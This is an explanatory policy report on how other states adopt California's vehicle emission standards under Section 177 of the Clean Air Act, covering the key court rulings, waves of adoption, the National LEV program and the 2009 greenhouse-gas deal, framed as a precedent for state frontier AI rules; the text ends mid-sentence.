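# States that adopt California's vehicle emission standards, and what their record implies for state frontier AI rules

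## How the Clean Air Act gives states two vehicle standards to choose from

Section 177 of the Clean Air Act, the main US statute on air pollution, allows a state to adopt California's emission standards for new cars and trucks in place of the federal ones. No state except California may write its own standards, so carmakers in the United States face at most two sets of limits, one from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and one from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). By May 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least part of California's standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Together with California, these adopters, usually called Section 177 states, accounted for about 40% of the country's new light-duty vehicle registrations.

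In an opt-in model, one state writes a rule and each other state chooses whether to adopt it. Section 177 of the Clean Air Act has applied this model to vehicle emission standards since 1977, and that experience is now relevant to frontier AI. California has passed a law that gives developers of the most capable AI models duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, and legislators in other states have to decide whether to follow. No federal statute offers them an equivalent of section 177. But in both fields, a rule spreads only where individual states choose to adopt it, and Congress can stop it.

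### Why Congress preempted the states but spared California

Congress first authorized national emission standards for cars in 1965. James Quigley of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare argued for them by asking senators to imagine designing a car for one law in Delaware, another in Maryland and a third in Pennsylvania. "You would go out of your mind," he told them, in testimony that the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) reproduces. But the 1965 act did not expressly forbid states from setting their own limits. By 1967 California had set its own, and several other states were preparing to do the same.

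Manufacturers then asked Congress for a single national standard. They make design decisions years before a car goes on sale, and the House committee accepted that they needed clear and consistent answers about emissions to produce at scale. Congress responded with preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter. The provision, now section 209(a) of the act, appears in the U.S. Code's *State standards* and bars states and localities from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". States can still regulate the use and movement of registered vehicles.

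Courts have read the ban broadly, which leaves states few ways around it. The air quality agency for the Los Angeles area once required operators of vehicle fleets to buy or lease cleaner models. It argued that a rule for buyers was not an emission standard for manufacturers, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2004. The ban also covers sales quotas for electric cars. EPA said in 1993 that it did not, but later reversed its position, and two federal appeals courts ruled in 1998 and 2000 that it did.

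Early drafts of the 1967 law would have preempted all fifty states. California's delegation won an exception with two arguments, which the National Research Council documents. The first was the severity of the state's smog, which chemists at the California Institute of Technology had traced largely to cars. The second was that California had already begun regulating car emissions, requiring controls on crankcase fumes in 1961 and setting the nation's first tailpipe limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in 1964. Senator George Murphy of California told colleagues that the state would "act as a testing agent for various types of controls", and that the whole country would benefit from the research. Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted the remark in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* in 2026 as the reasoning behind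 the scheme.

The compromise also benefited carmakers. They had wanted a single standard and feared having to meet fifty-one different ones. The Senate report pointed out that they would now face only one possible variation from the national rule.

The exception covers any state that had adopted emission standards, other than crankcase standards, before March 30, 1966. It does not name California, but California was the only state that met this condition. A state that later developed equally bad air or an equally capable regulator could not qualify.

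### The three grounds for refusing a waiver

California's standards do not escape preemption automatically. For each one CARB must ask EPA for a waiver, a decision under section 209(b) that lifts preemption for that standard. EPA gives public notice, offers a hearing and takes comments. It must then grant the waiver unless it finds that one of three things is true:

- California acted arbitrarily and capriciously in determining that its standards are, in the aggregate, at least as protective of public health and welfare as the federal ones.
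- California does not need such standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards and their enforcement procedures are inconsistent with section 202(a), the provision under which EPA sets the federal limits.

Congress added the words "in the aggregate" in 1977. Before then, every California limit had to be at least as strict as its federal counterpart. California cared most about nitrogen oxides, an ingredient of smog, but it was hard to cut them steeply while also meeting the federal limit on carbon monoxide. The change let the state offset a looser limit on one pollutant with a stricter limit on another. In model year 1982, according to the National Research Council's report, California allowed 7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, compared with the federal limit of 3.4, but only 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides, compared with the federal limit of 1.0.

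Until that change in 1977, any car that met California's limits also met the federal ones, so a manufacturer could sell it anywhere, and some did. Afterwards, a car that met California's limits could fail a federal one. Ford wanted to keep selling its California cars nationwide and sued when EPA refused. In *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit sided with EPA, ruling that Congress had not meant to let carmakers treat California's standards as an alternative to the federal ones in the rest of the country. A manufacturer can still build one car that meets both sets of limits, but California's rules bind sales in another state only if that state adopts them.

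The second ground, need, has caused the most argument because it can be read in two ways. EPA traditionally asked whether California needs its own vehicle program as a whole, and given the state's smog problem, the answer is nearly always yes. Under the stricter reading, California must need the particular standard in its application. The two readings usually lead to the same result for smog but not for greenhouse gases, because carbon dioxide mixes evenly through the world's atmosphere and does no special harm near the road where a car emits it. EPA used the stricter reading to refuse a greenhouse-gas waiver in 2008 and to withdraw one in 2019, and it reversed both decisions under later presidents.

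The third ground is mostly a test of feasibility. A standard passes this test if the technology to meet it already exists, or if there is enough time to develop and apply that technology at a reasonable cost. EPA also checks that a manufacturer can comply with both the federal and the California test procedures.

A waiver's opponents bear the burden of proof on all three grounds. The House committee that revised the criteria in 1977 wrote that EPA was not to overturn California's judgment lightly. EPA has granted more than 100 waivers and related authorizations since 1967. In 1993 it concluded that section 209(b) gives it no authority to consider what happens if other states adopt the standard. The decision therefore formally depends only on conditions in California, although it can affect some 40% of the national car market.

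### What section 177 added in 1977

Ten years after Congress barred every state except California from setting emission standards for new cars, many of the other states were missing federal deadlines for clean air. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set national limits on certain pollutants in outdoor air, such as ozone and fine particles, and each state must submit a plan for meeting those limits. Cars were a large part of the problem, but federal preemption kept these states from regulating new ones, so they asked Congress for the right to use California's cleaner standards. The House committee agreed that preemption was now interfering with the protection of public health. It also thought the extra burden on carmakers would be small, because they already had to build cars for California.

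Section 177 of the Clean Air Act, codified as *New motor vehicle emission standards in nonattainment areas*, lets a state adopt and enforce California's standards on three conditions. The state must have a certain kind of approved air-quality plan. Its standards must be identical to California standards that have a waiver. Automakers and states have fought in court over the exact meaning of this "identicality requirement". Finally, both California and the adopting state must have adopted the standards at least two years before the model year in which they take effect. In 1990 Congress also prohibited any state action that would force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal car and the California car.

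The first condition determines which states are eligible. A state must have "plan provisions approved under this part", and that part of the Act deals with areas that have trouble meeting the national air limits. EPA's *Air Plan Approval; Connecticut; Low Emissions Vehicles Program* (2024), which approved Connecticut's adoption of the California rules, notes that the part covers three situations. A state may contain a nonattainment area, where the air currently fails a national limit, or a maintenance area, where the air once failed and now passes. Or it may belong to the Ozone Transport Region, a group of northeastern and mid-Atlantic states that Congress treats together because ozone and its ingredients drift across their borders. Connecticut qualified on several grounds, including ozone nonattainment areas and a maintenance plan for fine particles. A state outside the region whose air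 has always met the limits has no such plan and cannot use section 177.

An eligible state does not need EPA's permission to adopt California's standards. EPA approved Connecticut's regulations in 2024 to make them part of the state's federally approved air plan, but they had been in effect under state law since 2013. Some members of the public had objected, citing concerns about battery safety and rare earth mining. EPA replied that these concerns were irrelevant because Connecticut could only adopt California's standards unchanged.

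Adoption is also voluntary. The House committee described section 177 as a grant of authority and barred EPA from requiring any state to use it. A state may adopt some of California's programs and not others, so the number of Section 177 states varies by program.

A state may adopt a Californian standard before EPA has granted the waiver, but it may not enforce the standard until then. EPA can be slow. In August 1990, CARB requested a waiver for its rule on onboard systems that detect faults in emission controls, which covered cars from model year 1994 onward, and EPA granted it in October 1996. The two-year rule, however, pushes states to adopt early. EPA approved California's newest car rules in December 2024, and they were due to begin with model year 2026, so a state that had waited for the waiver would have been too late for the first year. States therefore often adopt a rule before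 they know whether they will be able to enforce it. They also can't enforce it if the waiver is later cancelled, as three of California's were by Congress in June 2025.

### The standards on offer

California has several sets of emission rules for cars. The low-emission vehicle (LEV) standards, which the California Air Resources Board (CARB) first adopted in 1990, limit smog-forming tailpipe pollutants, partly through an average that each manufacturer's fleet must meet. The greenhouse-gas standards, which followed a 2002 state law and first applied to model year 2009, limit carbon dioxide and other climate-warming emissions from new cars. The zero-emission vehicle (ZEV) mandate requires manufacturers to supply a rising share of cars with no exhaust emissions. According to CARB's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation*, the original 1990 version called for 2% in 1998 and 10% in 2003, and the board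 loosened it repeatedly when the technology lagged.

Advanced Clean Cars, or ACC I, combined all of these in 2012. Its 2022 successor, ACC II, tightened the LEV standards and replaced the ZEV mandate from model year 2026 on, but left the greenhouse-gas limits at their 2025 level, according to EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle and Engine Pollution Control Standards* (2024). Most of the recent conflict is over ACC II. It requires zero-emission models to make up 35% of the new cars that manufacturers supply to California in model year 2026, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2024), and 100% by 2035. Plug-in hybrids, which still have a gasoline engine, can count toward those figures.

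Similar rules apply to trucks. Advanced Clean Trucks requires manufacturers to sell a growing share of zero-emission trucks, reaching 40% to 75% of sales by 2035, depending on vehicle class. The Heavy-Duty Omnibus rule cuts the nitrogen oxides that new heavy-duty engines may emit.

### From one state's rule to a national one

These provisions suggest a hopeful five-step account of how one state's rule could end up governing the country. First, California keeps its rule because EPA grants the waiver and the waiver survives. Second, other states copy the rule. Third, Republican-led states join as well as Democratic ones. Fourth, each adoption makes it easier for CARB to strengthen the rule, since carmakers already have to build for a larger share of the market. Fifth, Congress or EPA adopts the rule for everyone instead of overriding it.

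The Clean Air Act provides the legal means for only the first two steps. Whether adoption by some states makes others more likely to follow, a sequence known as a cascade, depends on politics and the car market. The final step has an early precedent, because the federal government adopted California's crankcase and tailpipe standards for model year 1968. But section 177 did not exist then, and federal officials did not need a bloc of other states to adopt California's rules first, so the precedent does not support the steps in between.

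## What a state must copy when it adopts California's rules

A state that adopts California's vehicle standards may leave some out, but it may not change the ones it adopts. Section 177 of the Clean Air Act requires them to be "identical to the California standards for which a waiver has been granted" for the same model year. A state's rule can therefore fail this requirement because its content differs from California's, because California has no such rule for that model year, or because EPA has not granted a waiver.

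The third-vehicle ban of 1990 forbids an adopting state from doing anything that has the effect of creating a car "different than a motor vehicle or engine certified in California" (U.S. Code, 2001). The same amendment bars the state from limiting the sale of any car that California has certified as meeting California's standards.

Courts settled much of what these provisions mean in practice in lawsuits that carmakers brought against New York and Massachusetts in the 1990s. Both states had copied California's 1990 LEV program, which included the original ZEV mandate. Ten other states between Virginia and Maine had pledged to do the same and were waiting to see whether New York would win.

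### Cars without the gasoline

New York adopted the LEV program in May 1992 but not California's companion program for cleaner, lower-sulfur gasoline, which it considered poor value. The carmakers objected that a car's emissions depend partly on its fuel, so a state that adopted only the rules for cars had not copied California's program.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected the argument that the state had to copy California's fuel rules in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (1994). Section 177 covers only standards that have a waiver, and California's fuel rules do not need one, because Congress exempted them from preemption in a separate provision. New York could not have used section 177 to copy the fuel rules. It would have had to ask EPA for approval under the Act's fuel provisions.

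The carmakers replied that California's exemption for fuel amounted to an automatic waiver. The judges disagreed, reading "has been granted" to require that someone actually grant the waiver. They also noted that New York had copied California's test procedures, including a manufacturer's right to certify a car on California's cleaner gasoline, so any car that passed certification in California would also pass in New York.

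### What counts as a third vehicle

The carmakers also argued that New York's gasoline would force them to build a third vehicle. The third-vehicle ban was in neither the House nor the Senate bill; a conference committee added it in October 1990. The committee explained only that a third type of car would burden manufacturers, so the courts had to decide how different a car must be to count as one.

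Catalytic converters clean a car's exhaust, and the companies predicted that high-sulfur gasoline would damage them, especially those containing palladium. They might have to use a different metal or move the converter closer to the engine. The sulfur might also trigger false dashboard warnings and lead to more replacements, so they would want to bolt the converter on instead of welding it. In their view, any such change for New York conditions produced a third vehicle.

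The federal trial court for the Northern District of New York disagreed in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Ass'n v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (1994). It reasoned that New York had not required any of these changes, so redesigning cars for the state would be the companies' own choice. Some California cars would also run on high-sulfur gasoline when their owners moved away or filled up across the state line, and the companies did not plan to redesign those cars or warn their buyers. The appeals court affirmed the decision in January 1996, according to the First Circuit's *American Automobile Manufacturers Association v. Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection* (1998).

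The same issue arose when New York copied California's sales quota for zero-emission vehicles (the ZEV mandate). The trial court initially struck the quota down, reasoning that electric cars would need special features to cope with New York winters, which would make them third vehicles, and that the quota would limit sales of other California-certified cars.

The Second Circuit reversed both rulings in 1994. It considered fitting a stronger heater for New York to be a manufacturer's marketing decision, and California had by then changed its definition of a zero-emission vehicle to allow a heater that burns fuel. On the sales limit, the judges read the law as protecting the types of car a manufacturer could sell, not the number. A manufacturer could sell as many gasoline cars as it liked, provided it also sold the matching share of electric ones or bought credits from a competitor. The court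 conceded that the quota might reduce gasoline car sales in practice, because the market is finite, but reasoned that it made no sense to punish New York for copying California exactly when Congress had told states to do so.

This leaves the third-vehicle ban with a fairly narrow role, mostly limiting how a state enforces the standards it has copied. According to the Second Circuit, a state could violate the ban by using imprecise tests to check compliance, or by demanding remedies that unduly burden manufacturers. The court did not decide what would happen if a state's climate forced changes to the emission controls themselves, or left a car unable to provide basic transportation.

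### Adopting before the waiver arrives

New York adopted California's LEV program more than seven months before EPA granted California a waiver for it in January 1993. Section 177 lets a state "adopt and enforce" standards that have a waiver, and the carmakers argued that the waiver had to come before either step. The Second Circuit ruled that a state needs the waiver only before enforcement. Adopting early had given manufacturers more notice of New York's plans, and the two-year lead time already protected them from surprises.

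The court also remarked that the companies had little reason to claim uncertainty, since EPA almost always approved California's requests. That was fair in 1994, but EPA and Congress have since refused or revoked waivers, so a manufacturer may have to prepare for a state rule that never becomes enforceable.

New York did lose on lead time. A state must adopt the standards at least two years before the model year starts, but carmakers start producing different models at different times. General Motors showed that it would begin building model year 1995 cars less than two years after New York's adoption. The Second Circuit treated the model year as starting on a single date for the whole industry, so New York could not enforce its rules against any manufacturer until model year 1996.

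Six months later, the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, reached the opposite conclusion in *American Automobile v. Commissioner, MA EPA*. It accepted EPA's position that the two years run separately for each engine family, a group of vehicles with the same emission controls. Massachusetts had adopted its rules on January 31, 1992, so it could apply them to any 1995 model that went into production more than two years after that date. For a time, carmakers got different amounts of notice in neighboring states under the same federal statute. In January 1995, EPA issued a rule defining "model year" under section 177.

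### When California drops its own rule

In 1996 California repealed its ZEV quota for model years 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% requirement for 2003. In place of the quota, CARB signed agreements with the seven largest carmakers. They promised to fund battery research and supply a certain number of electric cars to California over the next few years. If they broke their promises, CARB could seek damages or bring the quota back.

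New York kept the original quota, and the carmakers sued again. The state argued that the quota only helped enforce other emission limits and was not itself a standard, so it did not have to match any California rule. The trial court agreed, but the Second Circuit reversed in August 1998 in *American Automobile Manufacturers Association v. Cahill*. It held that the quota was a standard because its only purpose was to reduce emissions. EPA had once granted a waiver for this standard, but California no longer applied it, and the court ruled that other states "cannot opt-in to a California standard that no longer exists."

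In 1977, they reasoned, Congress had assumed that carmakers would be building these cars for California anyway. If New York could keep a rule that California had abandoned, the companies might have to build cars for one much smaller market. States could also adopt different versions of an abandoned rule. California's quota had originally covered medium-duty vehicles, which New York's did not. If a third state revived the original version, manufacturers would face at least four sets of rules.

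Massachusetts rewrote its regulation to require carmakers to supply the numbers of electric cars they had promised California. It did not copy what California had promised in return, such as charging stations and help with purchases for state fleets.

In *Association of International Automobile Manufacturers v. Commissioner, Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection* (2000), the First Circuit asked EPA for its opinion, and EPA supported Massachusetts. The agency thought that agreements between California and carmakers would not normally count as standards, but that these should because they had replaced a binding quota, they carried severe penalties, and there were signs that the parties had intended to stop other states from copying them. The court disagreed. It held that a voluntary contract is not a standard, even if this makes it harder for other states to follow what California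 actually does, and that only Congress could extend section 177 to contracts.

These two decisions make adopting states depend heavily on California. A state cannot set stricter standards than California's, and it loses a standard when California repeals it, however bad the state's own air is. It can also lose one when California changes its methods. In 1996, CARB gave up a regulation but still obtained a commitment to supply electric cars, while New York and Massachusetts were left with neither an enforceable quota nor a contract.

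### Whether states can copy greenhouse-gas limits

In 2019 EPA took the position that section 177 does not cover greenhouse-gas standards. The part of the Act that contains section 177 is about meeting national air limits, and EPA has set no such limit for carbon dioxide. On this reading, other states could not adopt California's greenhouse-gas standards even if California had a waiver for them.

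EPA announced this view in the same action that withdrew California's waiver for those standards. The new reading made little practical difference while the waiver was gone. If a court had restored the waiver, California would have recovered its greenhouse-gas limits, but the states that had copied them might not have.

Under a later administration, EPA's *California State Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Standards; Advanced Clean Car Program* (2022) abandoned that position, restored the waiver, and confirmed that other states could adopt the greenhouse-gas standards if they met the usual conditions of section 177. When EPA approved Connecticut's program in 2024, it added that CARB's analysis linked California's greenhouse-gas and ZEV standards to reductions in the pollutants that form ozone and fine particles. This undermines the 2019 argument on its own terms, because national limits do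 exist for ozone and fine particles.

A future EPA could return to the 2019 reading, but courts would not necessarily follow it. In the Massachusetts case, the First Circuit asked for EPA's interpretation of section 177 and then ruled contrary to it, concluding that only courts decide whether federal law preempts a state's vehicle rule.

### What a state can leave out

States do have a choice among California's programs. Pennsylvania, for example, adopted the LEV standards without the ZEV mandate.

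Some early adopters left out smaller parts of a program. New York's 1992 program covered cars and light trucks but not the medium-duty vehicles in California's program. Massachusetts required new cars to be California-certified but did not adopt the fleet average, which caps the average emissions of all the cars a manufacturer sells in a year, because it preferred to let buyers determine the mix. The courts did not squarely approve either omission. The carmakers' 1992 complaint against New York did not challenge the missing vehicle class, and the First Circuit noted in 1994 that neither side had argued that states must adopt fleet averages. A state's freedom to choose between programs is therefore more certain than its freedom to leave out parts of one.

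States can also end their sales targets earlier than California does. Colorado and New Mexico adopted ACC II's targets only up to model year 2032, when the required share of zero-emission cars reaches 82%, and did not commit to the increase to 100% in 2035. Published accounts conflict on whether Delaware's targets end at 82% in 2032 or continue to 100% in 2035. Stopping early fits the wording of section 177, which lets a state adopt standards "for any model year" and compares them with California's for that same year.

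A state can also choose when to start, as long as it respects the two-year lead time. But a state that joins late must use California's percentage for the year in which it starts, even if far fewer of its residents buy electric cars. For model year 2026, ACC II sets that percentage at 35%, so a state that would prefer 20% must either adopt 35% or have no quota.

### Keeping the copy up to date

California amends its vehicle rules often, so an adopting state has to keep updating its own version to keep it identical. California does not always need a new waiver for an amendment, because an existing waiver can cover changes within its scope. But adopting states still need a way to bring the new text into their own law.

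Maryland adopts California's rules by dated incorporation. Its regulation lists the sections of California's code that apply in Maryland, each with the date of the version adopted. When California changes a section, Maryland keeps the old version until it completes its own rulemaking.

The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Air Quality Control Advisory Council Agenda* (2026) gives an idea of the work involved in copying California's rules. After Congress cancelled the waiver for ACC II in June 2025, CARB issued emergency rules that let manufacturers follow either the older ACC I standards or ACC II until the courts decide whether the cancellation was valid. CARB announced in March 2026 that it would make these rules permanent. The emergency rules affected 68 sections of California's code, and Maryland had copied 46 of them. The other 22 concerned the Heavy-Duty Omnibus truck rules,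 which Maryland had not adopted.

In June 2026 the department brought the necessary amendments to its advisory council. It did not expect them to reduce emissions, but said they would keep Maryland from reverting to federally certified cars, which can meet weaker standards. They would also leave the state ready to enforce ACC II if a court restored the waiver.

A state could avoid this work by having its regulation refer to California's code "as amended", so that its rules change automatically whenever California's do. But California's regulator would then be making the state's future rules, without any further vote or hearing in the state itself. Dated incorporation lets a state's own officials examine each change first, though after *Cahill* they have little room to refuse one. Once California has repealed the old version of a standard, other states can't enforce it either, so they must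 accept the new version or return to the federal rules.

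## Which states adopted California's rules and how they moved national standards

Seventeen states have adopted California's rules, in four waves. Northeastern states came first, in the 1990s. A second group adopted California's greenhouse-gas limits between 2004 and 2010. Five more states followed between 2018 and 2022, and from December 2022 some of the existing adopters also adopted ACC II. In the late 1990s and again in 2009, the prospect of more states applying California's rules helped persuade carmakers to accept stricter national standards. Both times, the states agreed to set some of California's rules aside for several years.

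The start years and market shares in the table below come from CARB's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022). Most of the ACC II entries come from Apadula's *The Advanced Clean Cars II Controversy*, a state-by-state survey from a clean energy center at North Carolina State University.

| State | LEV standards from model year | ZEV mandate from model year | Adopted ACC II? | Share of US new car sales, 2020 |
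|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1992 | 1990 | Yes | 11.0% |
| New York | 1993 | 1993 | Yes | 6.1% |
| Massachusetts | 1995 | 1995 | Yes | 2.1% |
| Vermont | 2000 | 2000 | Yes | 0.3% |
| Maine | 2001 | 2001 | No | 0.4% |
| Pennsylvania | 2001 | None | No | 3.9% |
| Connecticut | 2008 | 2008 | No, proposal withdrawn | 1.0% |
| Rhode Island | 2008 | 2008 | Yes | 0.3% |
| Washington | 2009 | 2025 | Yes | 1.7% |
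| Oregon | 2009 | 2009 | Yes | 1.0% |
| New Jersey | 2009 | 2009 | Yes | 3.5% |
| Maryland | 2011 | 2011 | Yes | 1.9% |
| Delaware | 2014 | 2027 | Yes, end date disputed | 0.3% |
| Colorado | 2022 | 2023 | Yes, until 2032 | 1.5% |
| Minnesota | 2025 | 2025 | No | 1.5% |
| Nevada | 2025 | 2025 | No | 0.8% |
| Virginia | 2025 | 2025 | No, governor announced exit in 2024 | 2.3% |
| New Mexico | 2026 | 2026 | Yes, until 2032 | 0.5% |
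| District of Columbia | Disputed | 2027 | Yes | Not counted |

Some of the earliest dates are nominal. The Second Circuit barred New York from enforcing the LEV program before model year 1996, and the original ZEV quota would not have required any electric cars before 1998. A "yes" for ACC II does not mean the state enforces it today, because Congress cancelled the waiver in June 2025 and several states have paused their sales targets.

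### Who decided in each wave

New York and Massachusetts adopted California's LEV program in 1992, and Vermont and Maine followed later in the decade. In all four states an environmental agency wrote the rule, although Massachusetts's agency was carrying out a 1990 state law. Connecticut, Rhode Island and New Jersey also adopted the program in the 1990s. EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1998) lists start years of 1998 for Connecticut and 1999 for the other two, about ten years before the dates CARB gives. The dates differ because these three states set their programs aside for a national deal and later returned to California's standards. At 2020 market shares, California and the four states that never left its program account for 19.9% of new car sales.

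California's 2002 law on greenhouse gases led to the second wave of adoptions. CARB wrote the limits in 2004, and twelve states and the District of Columbia had adopted them by 2010, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *States Adopting California's Clean Cars Standards*. Legislatures made the decision in New Jersey, Connecticut, Washington and Maryland, and the council made it in the District. In the other eight states (Vermont, New York, Maine, Rhode Island, Massachusetts, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Delaware), regulators amended their existing rules or wrote new ones. Regulators in Arizona and Florida also adopted California's standards in 2008, but both states repealed them in 2012 without needing a legislative vote.

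Six of these states acted in 2005. They may have been responding to CARB's limits rather than to one another. The limits first applied to model year 2009, which could begin as early as January 2008. Section 177 requires two years' notice, so a state that wanted to be sure of starting together with California had to act by about the end of 2005. The dates can't show whether New York's decision made Maine's more likely or whether both states would have acted anyway. The eight states that joined or returned to the program in this period raise the combined share to 33.5%, again at 2020 market shares.

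The third wave reached beyond the two coasts to Colorado, Minnesota, Nevada and New Mexico, and also added Virginia. Colorado's governor began that state's process with an executive order in 2018. Agencies wrote the rules in the first four states, while Virginia's legislature passed a statute. Washington had adopted the LEV standards in 2005 without the ZEV mandate, and its legislature added the mandate in 2020, starting with model year 2025.

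Most of these decisions came while EPA's 2019 withdrawal of the greenhouse-gas and ZEV waiver was in force, so the states adopted rules they could not yet enforce. CARB's 2021 edition of the same table listed the start years for those programs as tentative and left Minnesota's blank. The five newcomers raised the combined share to 40.1%.

Not all of the group then adopted ACC II. New York, Vermont and Washington did so in December 2022, within four months of California. Apadula dates Massachusetts's adoption to March 2023, Maryland's to September, Delaware's and New Mexico's to November, and the District of Columbia's to December. Colorado, New Jersey, Oregon and Rhode Island also adopted it. Agencies made these decisions through rulemaking, though some had little choice. State law requires Washington's regulators, for example, to adopt California's standards. Connecticut's regulators proposed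 the rule in 2023 and then withdrew it.

Every state that adopted ACC II had already adopted some of California's earlier car rules. At 2020 market shares, California and the states that adopted ACC II make up about 30% of new car sales, compared with about 40% for all states with any Californian standard. If adoption by some states made adoption by others more likely, the effect was not strong enough to get every state with earlier California rules to adopt a much more demanding one.

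### The northeastern petition

Because ozone drifts across state borders, a northeastern state could impose every practical control on its own sources and still exceed the federal limit. So in 1990 Congress gave the Ozone Transport Region a commission of the governors of twelve states from Virginia to Maine and the mayor of the District of Columbia. The commission could vote by majority to recommend control measures for the whole region. EPA had to review each recommendation and, if it approved one, order every member to comply.

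In the same 1990 law, Congress barred EPA from tightening the federal exhaust limits for cars before model year 2004, so the region could get cleaner cars in the 1990s only through California's standards.

Maine, Maryland and Massachusetts petitioned the commission in August 1993 to recommend the California program for every member. The commission agreed on February 1, 1994, over the opposition of Virginia, Delaware, New Jersey and New Hampshire. EPA approved the recommendation that December and ordered all thirteen jurisdictions to adopt the program.

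The order gave states two alternatives to the California program. A state could substitute other measures, which EPA had already judged impractical, but they had to cut nitrogen oxides by 14.1% and volatile organic compounds, the other main ingredient of ozone, by 13%. The California program was expected to cut them by only 4% and 2% by 2005. EPA would also release the states if every carmaker joined an equivalent national program, which the agency considered far better than thirteen state programs.

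Virginia sued, along with associations of carmakers and dealers, and in March 1997 the D.C. Circuit struck down the whole order. Judge Randolph, in *Virginia v. EPA* (1997), reasoned that section 177 leaves the decision to each state, so a federal order to use it takes away the choice Congress granted. Standards that EPA selects and imposes are in effect federal standards, and Congress had prohibited stricter federal standards before 2004. On rehearing, the court restored one part of the order, the definition of "model year" for states that adopt California's standards voluntarily.

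Randolph also noted that the governors of seven states, along with the District, had voted to require the program, but only New York, Massachusetts and Connecticut had enacted it. One likely reason is that a state acting alone paid the full cost of cleaner cars while pollution kept blowing in from its neighbors. California's regulators estimated that cost at $186.50 per car, a study for the manufacturers' association put it at $1,020, and the manufacturers' own estimates were much higher. A federal order would have solved the problem by making the states act together, while section 177 alone left each state to decide whether to go first.

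### The National Low Emission Vehicle program

The ruling did not affect each state's own right to adopt California's standards, and several states were doing so. By 1998 EPA counted six northeastern states whose programs could take effect in model year 1999, and Maine's could follow soon after. As more states in the region adopted California's standards while others kept the federal ones, carmakers would have to certify two versions of many models and manage separate supplies for neighboring states.

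The car companies offered to build cleaner cars for the whole country than EPA could legally require if the northeastern states set aside their California programs. EPA could not compel either side, so the National Low Emission Vehicle program, or National LEV, needed both the states and the companies to sign on.

The negotiations nearly failed when the states and the manufacturers each initialed their own version of an agreement and then gave up on resolving the last differences. In December 1997, EPA wrote the terms into a regulation that each party could accept or refuse. States had 45 days to answer and manufacturers had 60. A governor would first send a letter committing the state, and its regulators would then have a year or more to turn the commitment into binding rules. The manufacturers disliked this order because the governors openly acknowledged in the letters that the commitments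 did not yet have the force of law and that a legislature could override them.

The states that signed agreed to accept any car that met the National LEV standards until model year 2006, even if their own regulations called for California's. States that had no ZEV mandate also declared that they intended not to adopt one during that time. The manufacturers had wanted a firm promise, but the states refused to bind future legislatures.

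The states also kept several powers. Those with a ZEV mandate could retain it, and all of them could still adopt California's rules for heavy trucks. They could also adopt the California program as a backstop that would apply if the national one collapsed. The carmakers objected to backstops because they thought the risk of going back to dirtier cars was the best guarantee that a state would keep its word. The states also insisted on an early exit. If EPA had not issued mandatory standards at least as strict by December 15, 2000, their commitment would end two years sooner, with model year 2004.

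In return they got cleaner cars in places that would never have adopted California's rules. This mattered for the Northeast's own air because cars move across state lines with their owners. EPA modeled the region's 2015 emissions under National LEV and under California programs in the seven states that had adopted them or nearly done so. In summer, road vehicles would emit 1,899 tons of nitrogen oxides a day under the national program and 2,367 tons under the state programs. EPA found that the region's air would have been dirtier than under National LEV even if all thirteen jurisdictions had California programs. These results depend on the agency's guesses about later federal standards, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A somewhat weaker rule that covers the whole country can do more for a region than a stricter one that applies only there.

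New York, Massachusetts, Maine and Vermont still refused to join the National LEV program and kept California's stricter one. DieselNet's *Carmakers to push on with the National LEV program* (1998) described the offer by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler as cleaner cars in place of electric ones, even though EPA's regulation let states keep an existing ZEV mandate. The three companies decided to go ahead without the four states. In a second notice under the same title as the first, EPA found in March 1998 that all 23 manufacturers and nine jurisdictions had joined: Connecticut, Delaware, the District of Columbia, Maryland, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and Virginia.

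The first cars went on sale in the Northeast that autumn. *Emission Impossible?* (Murphy, 1998) reported that they would be 70% cleaner than the law required. Sales expanded to the rest of the country from model year 2001.

The holdout states kept California's standards and also got cleaner air from other states' cars, without giving up anything. They also helped bring the deal about, because carmakers would have gained little from a national program if no state had been willing to enforce California's standards. EPA credited the northeastern states and environmental groups with creating the opportunity for a deal by pushing for adoption of those standards across the region.

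Mandatory federal standards replaced National LEV after only a few years. EPA issued these "Tier 2" limits in February 2000, early enough to keep the states bound by their National LEV commitments until model year 2006. The Federal Register notice (2000) described the limits as building on technology that National LEV had brought into production. When their commitments expired, Connecticut, Rhode Island, New Jersey and Pennsylvania adopted California's standards, which by then included greenhouse-gas limits.

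### The greenhouse-gas deal of 2009

By early 2009 a dozen states had copied California's greenhouse-gas limits, but none could enforce them because EPA had denied California's waiver request in 2008. Carmakers were also suing in several states, arguing that the only practical way to cut a car's carbon dioxide is to burn less fuel, so the limits amounted to fuel-economy rules, which a separate federal law reserves for the national government. Two federal trial courts had rejected this argument and appeals were pending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California's Waiver Request Under the Clean Air Act to Control Greenhouse Gases* (2009).

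Barack Obama's election changed the carmakers' prospects. On January 21, 2009, the day after his inauguration, California asked EPA to reconsider its refusal. If EPA agreed and the appeals failed, carmakers would have to meet California's limits in a group of states at once.

This was especially awkward because the limits applied to the average emissions of all the cars a company sold in a year, and the company had to meet that average in each adopting state. Buyers in one state may prefer trucks while buyers in another prefer small cars, so a manufacturer could comply comfortably in California but fail in Maine with the same models.

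The administration announced a settlement on May 19, 2009. EPA would set the first federal greenhouse-gas standards for cars, jointly with fuel-economy standards from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for model years 2012 to 2016. The parties recorded their side of the bargain in letters to the two agencies. In its letter, the California Air Resources Board (2009) made two main concessions:

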